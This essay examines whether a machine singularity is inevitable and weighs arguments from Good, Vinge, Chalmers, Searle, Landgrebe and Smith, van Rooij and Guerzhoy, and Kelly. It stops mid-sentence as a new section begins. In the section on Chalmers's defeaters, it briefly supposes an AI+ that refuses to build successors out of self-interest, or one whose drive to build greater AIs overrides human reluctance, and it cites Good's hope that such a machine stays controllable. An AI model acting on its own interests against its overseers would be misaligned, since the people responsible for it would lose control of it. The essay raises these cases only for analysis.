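# Is the Singularity Inevitable, and Does Doubting Machine Intelligence Limit Technology?

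## What the claim of inevitability says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when intelligence greater than that of humans, most likely in machines, takes over invention and changes human affairs in ways people cannot now predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers began discussing it in the 1950s, and philosophers, economists and heads of technology companies have since joined them. Many of them think the singularity is possible, some think it is likely, and a smaller group holds that it is inevitable.

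That claim often comes with a second one, that anyone who doubts machines can surpass human intelligence is putting an arbitrary limit on technology. On this view, the doubter has the burden of proof and must name the law of nature that would prevent it.

### The terms and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) deliberately use the term loosely, to mean AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence on a range of different tasks. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) suggests a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. An intelligence explosion is a feedback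 loop in which AI improves AI, with each round making the next one faster or larger. The singularity is the transformation of human affairs that people expect from superintelligence, usually through such an explosion.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, and its application to history goes back to a conversation between the mathematician Ulam and John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, though it contains no date and no mention of thinking machines. In the sentence before it, Ulam recalled von Neumann's worry that people might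 stop being curious about science and that entirely different things might come to occupy the human mind. So von Neumann, at least as Ulam remembered him, could also imagine the acceleration ending because people had lost interest.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under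 control.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but he claimed only that it was "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was. He also opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, which would be an odd concern if it were going to arrive on time whatever people did.

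Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. The earliest example of *Singularity* in an online dictionary of science fiction is from a piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it he announced that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the result to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Fisher and Severini regard the piece as the first published statement that the singularity is inevitable. They also point out that Vinge was more certain of the event than of any process leading to it, which he considered unimportant and not yet predictable. He did not supply an argument until ten years later.

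### Vinge's argument of 1993

He supplied it at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes by which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
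- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The number of routes made Vinge more confident. But they are less independent than they look, since by his own account all but the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved at a remarkably steady pace for decades, and he based his date on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that period remain.

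The list also makes his claim broader than the one people usually attribute to him. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely much easier than building AI from scratch, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Someone who denies that machines can think would therefore still have to consider Vinge's singularity. More importantly here, an argument that some form of superhuman intelligence is coming does not by itself show that machine superintelligence is coming.

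Vinge supported the idea of a runaway with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt and "invent" mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals, and Vinge saw no reason why they would not create even more intelligent successors in even less time. The analogy makes the runaway imaginable but doesn't show how hard each step would be.

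In the next part of the paper, Vinge concedes that "maybe it won't happen at all" and gives two possible reasons. Roger Penrose and John Searle, philosophical critics of machine minds, might be right, or the brain might be a far more powerful computer than most people assumed. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain's power, and most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than is usually assumed, in which case computers might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion).

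Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity did not occur. Improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue them. People would have some very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". He expected this period to seem like a golden age and also to be an end of progress. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

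Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. In his view, each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so laws and customs against it merely ensure that someone else gets it first. He also argued that competition would undermine safety rules built into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

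Vinge doubted only whether the Singularity can happen. If it can, then in his view people can't choose to stop it, but they can influence how it arrives. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and that even the largest avalanche starts from something small.

### Four links

The claim that a machine singularity is coming combines four claims, and people who argue about it often defend or attack different ones.

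1. *Possible*: machines that far exceed human intelligence can exist.
2. *Can*: people are able to build them, with the knowledge, money, materials and time that they will actually have.
3. *Will*: people do build them.
4. *Runaway*: once such machines exist, they improve themselves or their successors fast enough to transform human affairs.

Good was confident about *runaway* and thought the rest slightly more likely than not to happen in his own century. Vinge treats *possible* and *can* as conditions, introduced by his "if", and uses his competition argument to try to show that *will* is certain once they are met. Chalmers argues only for what will happen "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, deliberate bans and the like, so he sets aside part of *will*.

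A chain of this kind is weaker than it feels. Suppose that someone is 90% confident of each link. The probability that all four hold is

P(possible) × P(can, given possible) × P(will, given both) × P(runaway, given all three) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

A two-in-three chance is high for an event of this size and justifies taking it seriously, but it is far from inevitability. To be 90% confident of the whole chain, the same person would need to be about 97.4% confident of each link.

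The word "given" matters in that formula. A person who suspects that no machine could ever be superintelligent has to set that suspicion aside when estimating whether people could build one *if* it were possible. Otherwise the same doubt is counted twice and the product comes out too low. It is also easy to cheat by splitting a forecast into many steps and giving each a modest-sounding probability, which makes almost anything look improbable. The 66% is an illustration, not anyone's estimate, and shows only that fairly high confidence in every part can coexist with real doubt about the whole. It also doesn't cover routes to superhuman intelligence through biology or human-computer teams, which would need their own chains of probabilities.

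Fisher and Severini make much the same point without numbers. They write that believing AGI is on the horizon requires accepting several separate claims about minds, history and technological growth, and that believing it in the strongest form requires being absolutely sure of all of them.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Even certainty about all four links would leave open what "inevitable" means. People use the word in at least three ways:

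- *Some day*: the event happens at some point in the future.
- *Whatever anyone does* (strict inevitability): the event happens at some point, and no choice open to people would prevent it.
- *Within n years*: no choice open to people would delay the event beyond a stated date.

Let T(c) be the number of years until superintelligence arrives if humanity takes course c, with T(c) infinite if it never arrives. The claim that it will arrive *some day* means that T is finite for the course people will actually take. *Whatever anyone does* means that T is finite for every course open to them. *Within n years* means that T is at most n for every such course. Each later claim implies the one before it but is not implied by it. If no course can delay superintelligence past 2036, then no course can prevent it, and if no course can prevent it, it will happen.

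A safe prediction about what people will do is a *some day* claim, but it is easily mistaken for a claim of strict inevitability. Somebody will almost certainly swim the English Channel next year, but that depends entirely on people choosing to do it, and a well-enforced ban would stop them. Similarly, it may be safe to predict that people will build superintelligence even if they could choose not to.

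Sliding from one meaning of "inevitable" to another does practical harm, as Borretti argued in the essay *On Inevitability* (31 August 2026). The essay accepts that engineers can probably improve on the brain eventually, since evolution cannot plan ahead or readily backtrack, and that over a long enough time the smart, fast and cheap may well displace the slow and expensive. But "inevitable" without a date covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. A person who is certain to die some day has no reason to die this afternoon. Similarly, even if humans will perhaps not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, it does not follow that anyone should build superintelligence today.

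The inference from "it will be built some day" to "we should build it now" fails because deciding to build now means choosing when and how, and *some day* specifies neither. The conclusion requires two more premises. The first is that the machine will be built *within n years*, with n small, so that waiting gains little. The second is that it matters who builds the machine, and that those now deciding would do it better than whoever came next. According to Borretti, executives of AI companies do argue that it is coming soon regardless, so they must build it first and build it right. This is a better argument than the one from the distant future, but it depends entirely on n being small.

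Borretti proposes the term "n-inevitable" for such dated claims and thinks the current ones are false, chiefly because only a few companies and people can advance the frontier, and only by spending enormous sums. Borretti also argues that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence, since it would leave humans powerless and eventually extinct. That conclusion rests on a separate judgement about the consequences, so a reader who expects superintelligence to be beneficial can reject it and still accept the point about the word.

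Vinge's text moves between these meanings. His window of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast, and he never claimed that no policy could shift it. In the passage about frightened governments, he claims strict inevitability but gives no date. He writes that progress "would continue" but doesn't say how fast, so a close reading leaves room for delay.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

This dispute is more about history and method than about computers, so Fisher and Severini sort the participants by how they think about technological change. Transformationalists believe that AI could soon reach AGI and alter society as we know it. Skeptics do not believe that AI can or will meet such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing.

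Strong transformationalists believe the outcome is certain. They include Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extends a law of exponential growth to the entire history of the universe. Fisher and Severini also include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming progress "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Both avoid Kurzweil's cosmic language. Weak transformationalists treat the outcome as a matter of probability. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two conditions for it, that present trends continue and that superintelligence proves feasible. He thought each was likely to hold but not guaranteed.

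Weak skeptics are willing to forecast the long run but reach a different conclusion. Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting S-shaped curves to historical data, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of such a curve for endless exponential growth. Using the same method on adoption figures from the early 2000s, Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the American figure was about 92% and rising. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, or that nearer problems deserve the attention. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years for a similar reason.

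Fisher and Severini's "strong skeptic" label covers both doubt and denial, which need quite different evidence. They apply it to Boden and Acemoglu, who are unsure whether the event will come and decline to predict either way, and to Searle, who on their reading holds that non-biological intelligence is impossible. A strong transformationalist, by contrast, is sure that the event will come.

Fisher and Severini say the camps disagree on three questions, and that science cannot prove an answer to any of them. The questions are whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They picture the last as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, the world stagnates; if the two keep pace, growth is steady; if innovations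 multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and the result is a singularity.

"Cannot prove" is fair, but some of the answers are harder to establish than others. Economists measure whether research is becoming more or less productive, and Fisher and Severini cite such measurements. Their claim is strongest for the choice of time span, because the parties disagree about what should count as evidence.

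None of the three questions is about whether people will choose to build the machines. Fisher and Severini discuss that only in their conclusion, where they suggest that believing AGI is inevitable may help bring it about, because states and companies that believe this will race to get it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Such an outcome would depend on beliefs, which people sometimes change.

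## Whether machines can exceed human intelligence

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so arguments that one can exist usually start from the brain instead.

### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Its cells follow the same physics and chemistry as everything else, and people have used it to prove theorems, design aircraft and eradicate smallpox. So the laws of nature evidently allow at least one arrangement of matter to produce human-level intelligence. Chalmers calls the brain a machine, meaning only a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

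This covers only human-level intelligence. To show that machines could exceed it, one has to argue that humans are not at the upper limit of intelligence. Evolution shaped the brain under limits that have little to do with thinking: a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, the body has to find enough food to run the brain, and nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second. Humans also evolved recently, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just now reached an upper limit on intelligence.

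In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that every physical quantity known to science has a limit, so intelligence presumably has one too, and asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The question is fair, because the argument from evolution is only about what is likely, and nobody has measured the limit. But the limit cannot be lower than the best human in each field. A machine that matched the best human in every field would have a wider range of expertise than anyone alive, and engineers could run thousands of copies of it. It might not count as superintelligent by Chalmers's definition, but it would outperform any human researcher.

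People can't necessarily build everything that nature produces. The Sun shows that fusing hydrogen releases energy, and physicists have been trying since the 1950s to build a power station on that principle, but no commercial one exists yet. Similarly, the brain supports the claim that machine intelligence is possible but leaves open whether people can build it.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

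Chalmers tried to close that gap. He gave talks on the subject in 2009, and after one of them a listener complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that he had refused to define his terms. The paper of 2010 defines them. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

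1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

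Chalmers's main support for human-level AI is the emulation argument. The brain is a machine, and people will before long have the capacity to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Anything that reproduced those patterns would count as AI. The argument depends mostly on the claim about capacity. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can in principle approach microphysical processes as closely as one likes, but this doesn't show how long the work would take. When the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers answered with a rough schedule. He allowed until about the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and across the whole brain, and one more for the body and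 its surroundings. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Allowing so much time makes the premise plausible, but it also means the estimates can't support a claim that superintelligence is near.

A person can still deny that the brain is a machine. According to a strong form of dualism, the mind is not physical but acts on the brain, and perhaps nobody could emulate or build such a mind. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this version. He still lists it as an objection that nobody has fully ruled out.

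Chalmers also offers an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this argument. Even if such intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced it, because nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failures. Our own existence therefore gives little information about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, since it evolved on a separate branch of life and observers could have existed without it. Chalmers accepted that such doubts make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation.

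The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he points out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Computer programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution probably are extendible. This requirement fits awkwardly with brain emulation, his best reason for expecting AI at all, because he concedes that past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He replies that emulated brains running on fast hardware, or in large groups, could help people find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it adds another step that has to succeed.

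Chalmers formalises Good's reasoning to argue that AI+ would lead to AI++. The first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ. If every system in the series can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough generations will produce superintelligence. This assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If returns diminish, the series may level off before it reaches AI++.

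### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two classes. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build the next system, or a decision to stop others from building it by legal, financial or military means. A motivational defeater could also arise in an AI+, which might decline to create successors because its designers made it that way or because it worked out that successors would not be in its interest.

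Chalmers distinguishes defeaters from obstacles that would make the argument itself fail. A structural obstacle would mean that no ability amplifies itself in the required way, for example because humans are near the upper limit. A correlation obstacle would mean that some ability does amplify itself, but improving it doesn't improve anything people care about, so that machines keep getting better at programming but no better at science. Chalmers thinks there is no knockdown argument against any of these possibilities, and he considers motivational defeaters the most likely to occur.

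This makes his conclusion much weaker than strict inevitability, since it applies only if nobody stops the work and nothing wrecks it. An enforced government ban on the research would not contradict it. Someone could accept his whole argument, put the chance of a permanent defeater at 40%, and conclude that superintelligence has a 60% chance of ever existing.

Chalmers keeps the qualification from being empty by refusing to define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity. Under that definition, he would be claiming only that a singularity will happen unless it doesn't. Some cases are still ambiguous. If the necessary computers cost more than the world can afford, people might call this a defeater or say the world never had the capacity. Chalmers says the difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but it matters for forecasting, because counting more things as defeaters makes the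 conclusion less predictive.

Chalmers discussed motivational defeaters with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They generally agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Chalmers also considers a possible reply from believers in inevitability, that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would be enough to overcome every reluctance. He grants that this may well be right if such a system comes first, but if others precede it, they might control it. Either way, this kind of singularity would become inevitable only after somebody had built a particular sort of machine, so the reply gives no reason to think that building the machine is inevitable.

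### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The journal that published Chalmers's article followed it with 26 commentaries. He counted about seven as wholeheartedly skeptical, and only three of those challenged his premises in detail. Others feared that AI would lack something, such as a body or a culture, and he replied that engineers could provide it. The best-known attempts to prove that machines cannot equal people are older and concern computers themselves rather than his argument.

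The philosopher J. R. Lucas published one in 1961. He used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's from 1931, which covers any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic (a formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction). Lucas's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a machine reproduces everything that a human mathematician can prove, some formal system F describes its output.
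2. Gödel's method produces a sentence G(F) that F cannot prove if F is consistent, and that is true in that case.
3. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the same goes for every other machine.

The problem is in the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F would be a complete description of a mathematician's own reasoning, far too complicated for anyone to check. People also get consistency wrong in much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. The human advantage therefore depends on an infallible insight into consistency, which humans don't seem to have.

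The physicist Roger Penrose developed the Gödelian argument at book length and concluded from it that the brain must use some quantum process that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks Gödelian arguments fail, but he points out that Penrose's would not undermine his own case even if it succeeded, because Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism. If natural brains can use a nonalgorithmic process, engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses it too.

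Known physics includes no process that can compute something a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot. Fox (2024) explains why in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Physicists therefore commonly accept a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no such process exists. Fox applies the thesis to intelligent machines, but it also covers brains, which are physical systems too. If the thesis is true, brains have no access to the uncomputable and Penrose is wrong. If it is false, machines might exploit whatever makes it false, so neither case leaves an advantage that only humans can have.

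In a related argument against Chalmers, the logician Selmer Bringsjord reasoned that a machine at the level of a Turing machine can never create one that computes more, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence (AI++). Chalmers replied that intelligence and computational class are different things. If humans are at the Turing level, then so are mice and apes, and nobody has shown that Einstein was close to the highest intelligence possible at that level.

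### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle accepted that a computer might answer questions as well as a person, but he denied that this would show it understood them. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as the answers of a fluent speaker. The man doesn't understand a word, but he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

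The most common reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. Defenders of the reply say that a second mind, which the man can't access, might then be running on the same brain. Intuition is little help at about this point, and philosophers have been arguing over it for more than forty years.

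Whether Searle is right about the Chinese room hardly matters to the question of capability. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument cannot show that they would be worse. If the room answered questions about tumours better than any oncologist, patients would benefit whether or not anything inside it understood cancer. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone in his argument, and notes that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whatever was going on inside them. He sets aside Ned Block's objection in the same way. Block described a machine that carries on a perfect conversation by looking up stored replies.

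Searle also accepted that some machines can think. He held that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial system with the same causal powers could think too. This view is narrower than the one Fisher and Severini attribute to him. The Chinese room is an important argument about whether AI systems have minds, but it doesn't imply any limit on what they can do.

### The argument from complex systems

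Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician who builds AI software, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that an artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They describe human intelligence as a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system in constant exchange with a body and its surroundings. Such a system keeps changing its own parts and how they interact, and it never settles into a stable pattern from which anyone could draw a representative sample. Mathematicians can model simple systems such as planetary orbits very well, but they have only partial and short-lived models of complex ones. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can put human intelligence into a computer, because computers can run only mathematical models.

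Machine learning seems to avoid this problem, since an algorithm finds a model of thinking in data instead of an engineer writing one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the data come from the past. In a system without stable statistics, the past does not represent the future, so the learned model fails when circumstances change. This is the most useful part of their case because it describes a real weakness of learned systems and gives a reason to expect trouble in open-ended settings such as long conversations and politics.

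But predicting a complex system is a different task from building something that works like one. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, yet their simulations produce realistic storms. An artificial researcher would not have to predict what a particular scientist will think. Chalmers's emulation argument likewise requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Evolution is a further difficulty, since it produced brains that cope with a changing world without having a mathematical model of anything.

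Even if human intelligence cannot be reproduced, a machine might still exceed it by other means. Engineers built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings without fully modelling a bird. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no artefact could have whatever lets people handle unstable surroundings, and their argument about modelling the brain doesn't show that.

### The intractability proof of 2024

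Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more exact attempt from cognitive science in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it (the *possible* link), but they deny that anybody could find the right program in practice (the *can* link).

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on human behaviour and free use of every machine-learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She draws pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, where s is a situation and b is something that a human might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

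*Given* a number K and a way of sampling from D, *find* a program no longer than K for an algorithm A which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would pass, that chance is 1%. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than that, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. Both δ and ε can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

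Van Rooij and colleagues use a proof by reduction. They show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also efficiently solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a person receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The person is promised that one of two statements is true and must decide which. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

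Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method M. She gives M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and sets K equal to k. M returns an algorithm, which she tests on fresh samples. She repeats this many times and keeps the best algorithm. If a perfect short program exists, the best algorithm should beat chance. If none exists, nothing M returns will beat chance. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such M exists.

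"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient solutions, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the time needed grows very quickly as the situations get larger. If it doubled with every added bit, going from 20 bits to 60 would multiply it by about a trillion. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also conclude that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are false and misleading.

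The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in van Rooij and colleagues' argument, which uses the letter D in two senses. In the description of the problem, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the proof, D is any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human data, but the reduction gives it arbitrary data from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that van Rooij and colleagues describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". Her method could therefore fail on that data and still succeed on human data.

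Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Records of human chess moves, for instance, have to reflect the rules of chess. Guerzhoy shows why this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, although computers learned to do this in 2012. It would also show that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

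The theorem does establish that no efficient method learns every efficiently sampled pattern, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. Real learning methods avoid this limit by having an inductive bias, a built-in leaning toward some patterns over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suited natural images. Children learn to behave like humans from a limited sample of human behaviour, presumably because they are born with a suitable bias. No one knows whether engineers can find one that suits general intelligence.

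Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound because it assumes idealised conditions, while real engineers have worse data and fewer methods. But letting D be arbitrary makes the task harder, so the bound doesn't hold. Guerzhoy also considers whether someone could repair the proof by pointing to unlearnable parts of human behaviour, such as messages that people encrypt with a secret key. A machine couldn't predict those messages, but no other person could either. He adds that he has not proved the opposite, so whether learning from human behaviour is tractable remains an open question.

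Two further points hold regardless of the dispute. First, Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls a search *bound* to succeed should describe a feasible method for carrying it out. That would be too much to ask of an ordinary forecast, but calling something inevitable is a stronger claim. Second, even a repaired theorem would concern machines that imitate people, and a system can design better drugs while being quite unlike a human being.

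### Intelligence without a single scale

Kelly's main objection is that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on a single ladder of intelligence, though people picture one with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and machines about to pass them. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks. Kelly thinks of minds as mixtures of many separate abilities. On this view, human minds are one peculiar mixture among a vast number, and machine minds will be others, different from ours but not superior.

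Chalmers had already tried to state his argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. He replaces intelligence with two abilities. Systems with more of the first, G, can build systems with still more of it. The second, H, is something people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, then both abilities will grow far beyond human levels unless something prevents it. This answers Kelly's point about the ladder, but which abilities rise together is an empirical question, as Chalmers acknowledges. He expects G to be linked more firmly to science than to happiness.

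Kelly also invokes an engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything, so a general-purpose mind would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. But the rule applies only to designs with the same resources, and one with far greater resources can be better at everything, as a present-day phone is a better calculator, clock and map than the separate devices of 1980. A large data centre draws more than a million times the power of a brain. Kelly expects combinations of AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, and denies only that a single entity will do everything better. His objection therefore counts against superintelligence defined as superiority in nearly all cognitive work, but much less against a group of specialised systems that together do better science than people.

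In theory, any computer can run any program, given unlimited memory and time. In practice time is limited, and Kelly also argues that only something very like human tissue could produce very human-like thought at a useful speed, so having a baby would be easier than building such a machine. If he is right, emulating brains on silicon is a poor route to AI, but other routes don't need the machine to think as humans do.

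### What would rule out a better researcher

A useful concrete target is a machine that does scientific research better than the best human teams. It needn't be conscious or resemble a person, and it can be bad at unrelated tasks such as telling jokes.

Strong dualism would be a serious obstacle to machines exceeding human intelligence if there were evidence for it. Neuroscientists would have to find brain cells firing in ways that no physical cause explains, and show that scientific reasoning depends on those events. Even then, one would have to show that machines could not reach the same results in another way.

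A proof of intractability could rule out machines that exceed human intelligence, but it would have to apply to research in the actual world, with all the regularities that scientists exploit. It would need to show that every practical way of searching for a better researcher takes an impossible amount of time or energy, and still be compatible with the fact that evolution produced human researchers. Nobody has come close to such a proof. Someone could also rule out such machines by showing that physics allows no arrangement of matter to do much better at research than a group of human brains.

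Most existing impossibility results don't rule out machines that exceed human intelligence. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many such results, including undecidability, physical limits on inference and the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems. Undecidability and the physical limits apply to human scientists as well as machines. The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all possible problems, but scientists only have to succeed in the actual world. Some other entries in the survey, such as the unpredictability of superhuman AI, concern what people could know about a machine more capable than themselves, so they aren't evidence that such a machine will never exist.

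Kelly warns against "thinkism", the belief that more thinking is all that progress needs. Progress also needs experiments, which limit its speed. Cells take days or months to respond to a treatment, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A machine would have to wait for its experiments as humans do, though it could choose better ones and learn more from the results.

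Failed attempts to build such a machine would also be evidence, though weaker than any of these results. Chalmers acknowledged in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that many of the failed predictions had not been obviously unreasonable when researchers made them. This made him cautious about his own optimism. A long run of such failures should lower confidence that people *can* build the machine, though it would be little evidence about whether one is *possible*.

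## Whether doubting machine intelligence puts a limit on technology

No known law of nature rules out a machine that does research better than people. Some believers in superintelligence go further and accuse doubters of holding technology back. Written out in steps, their argument runs:

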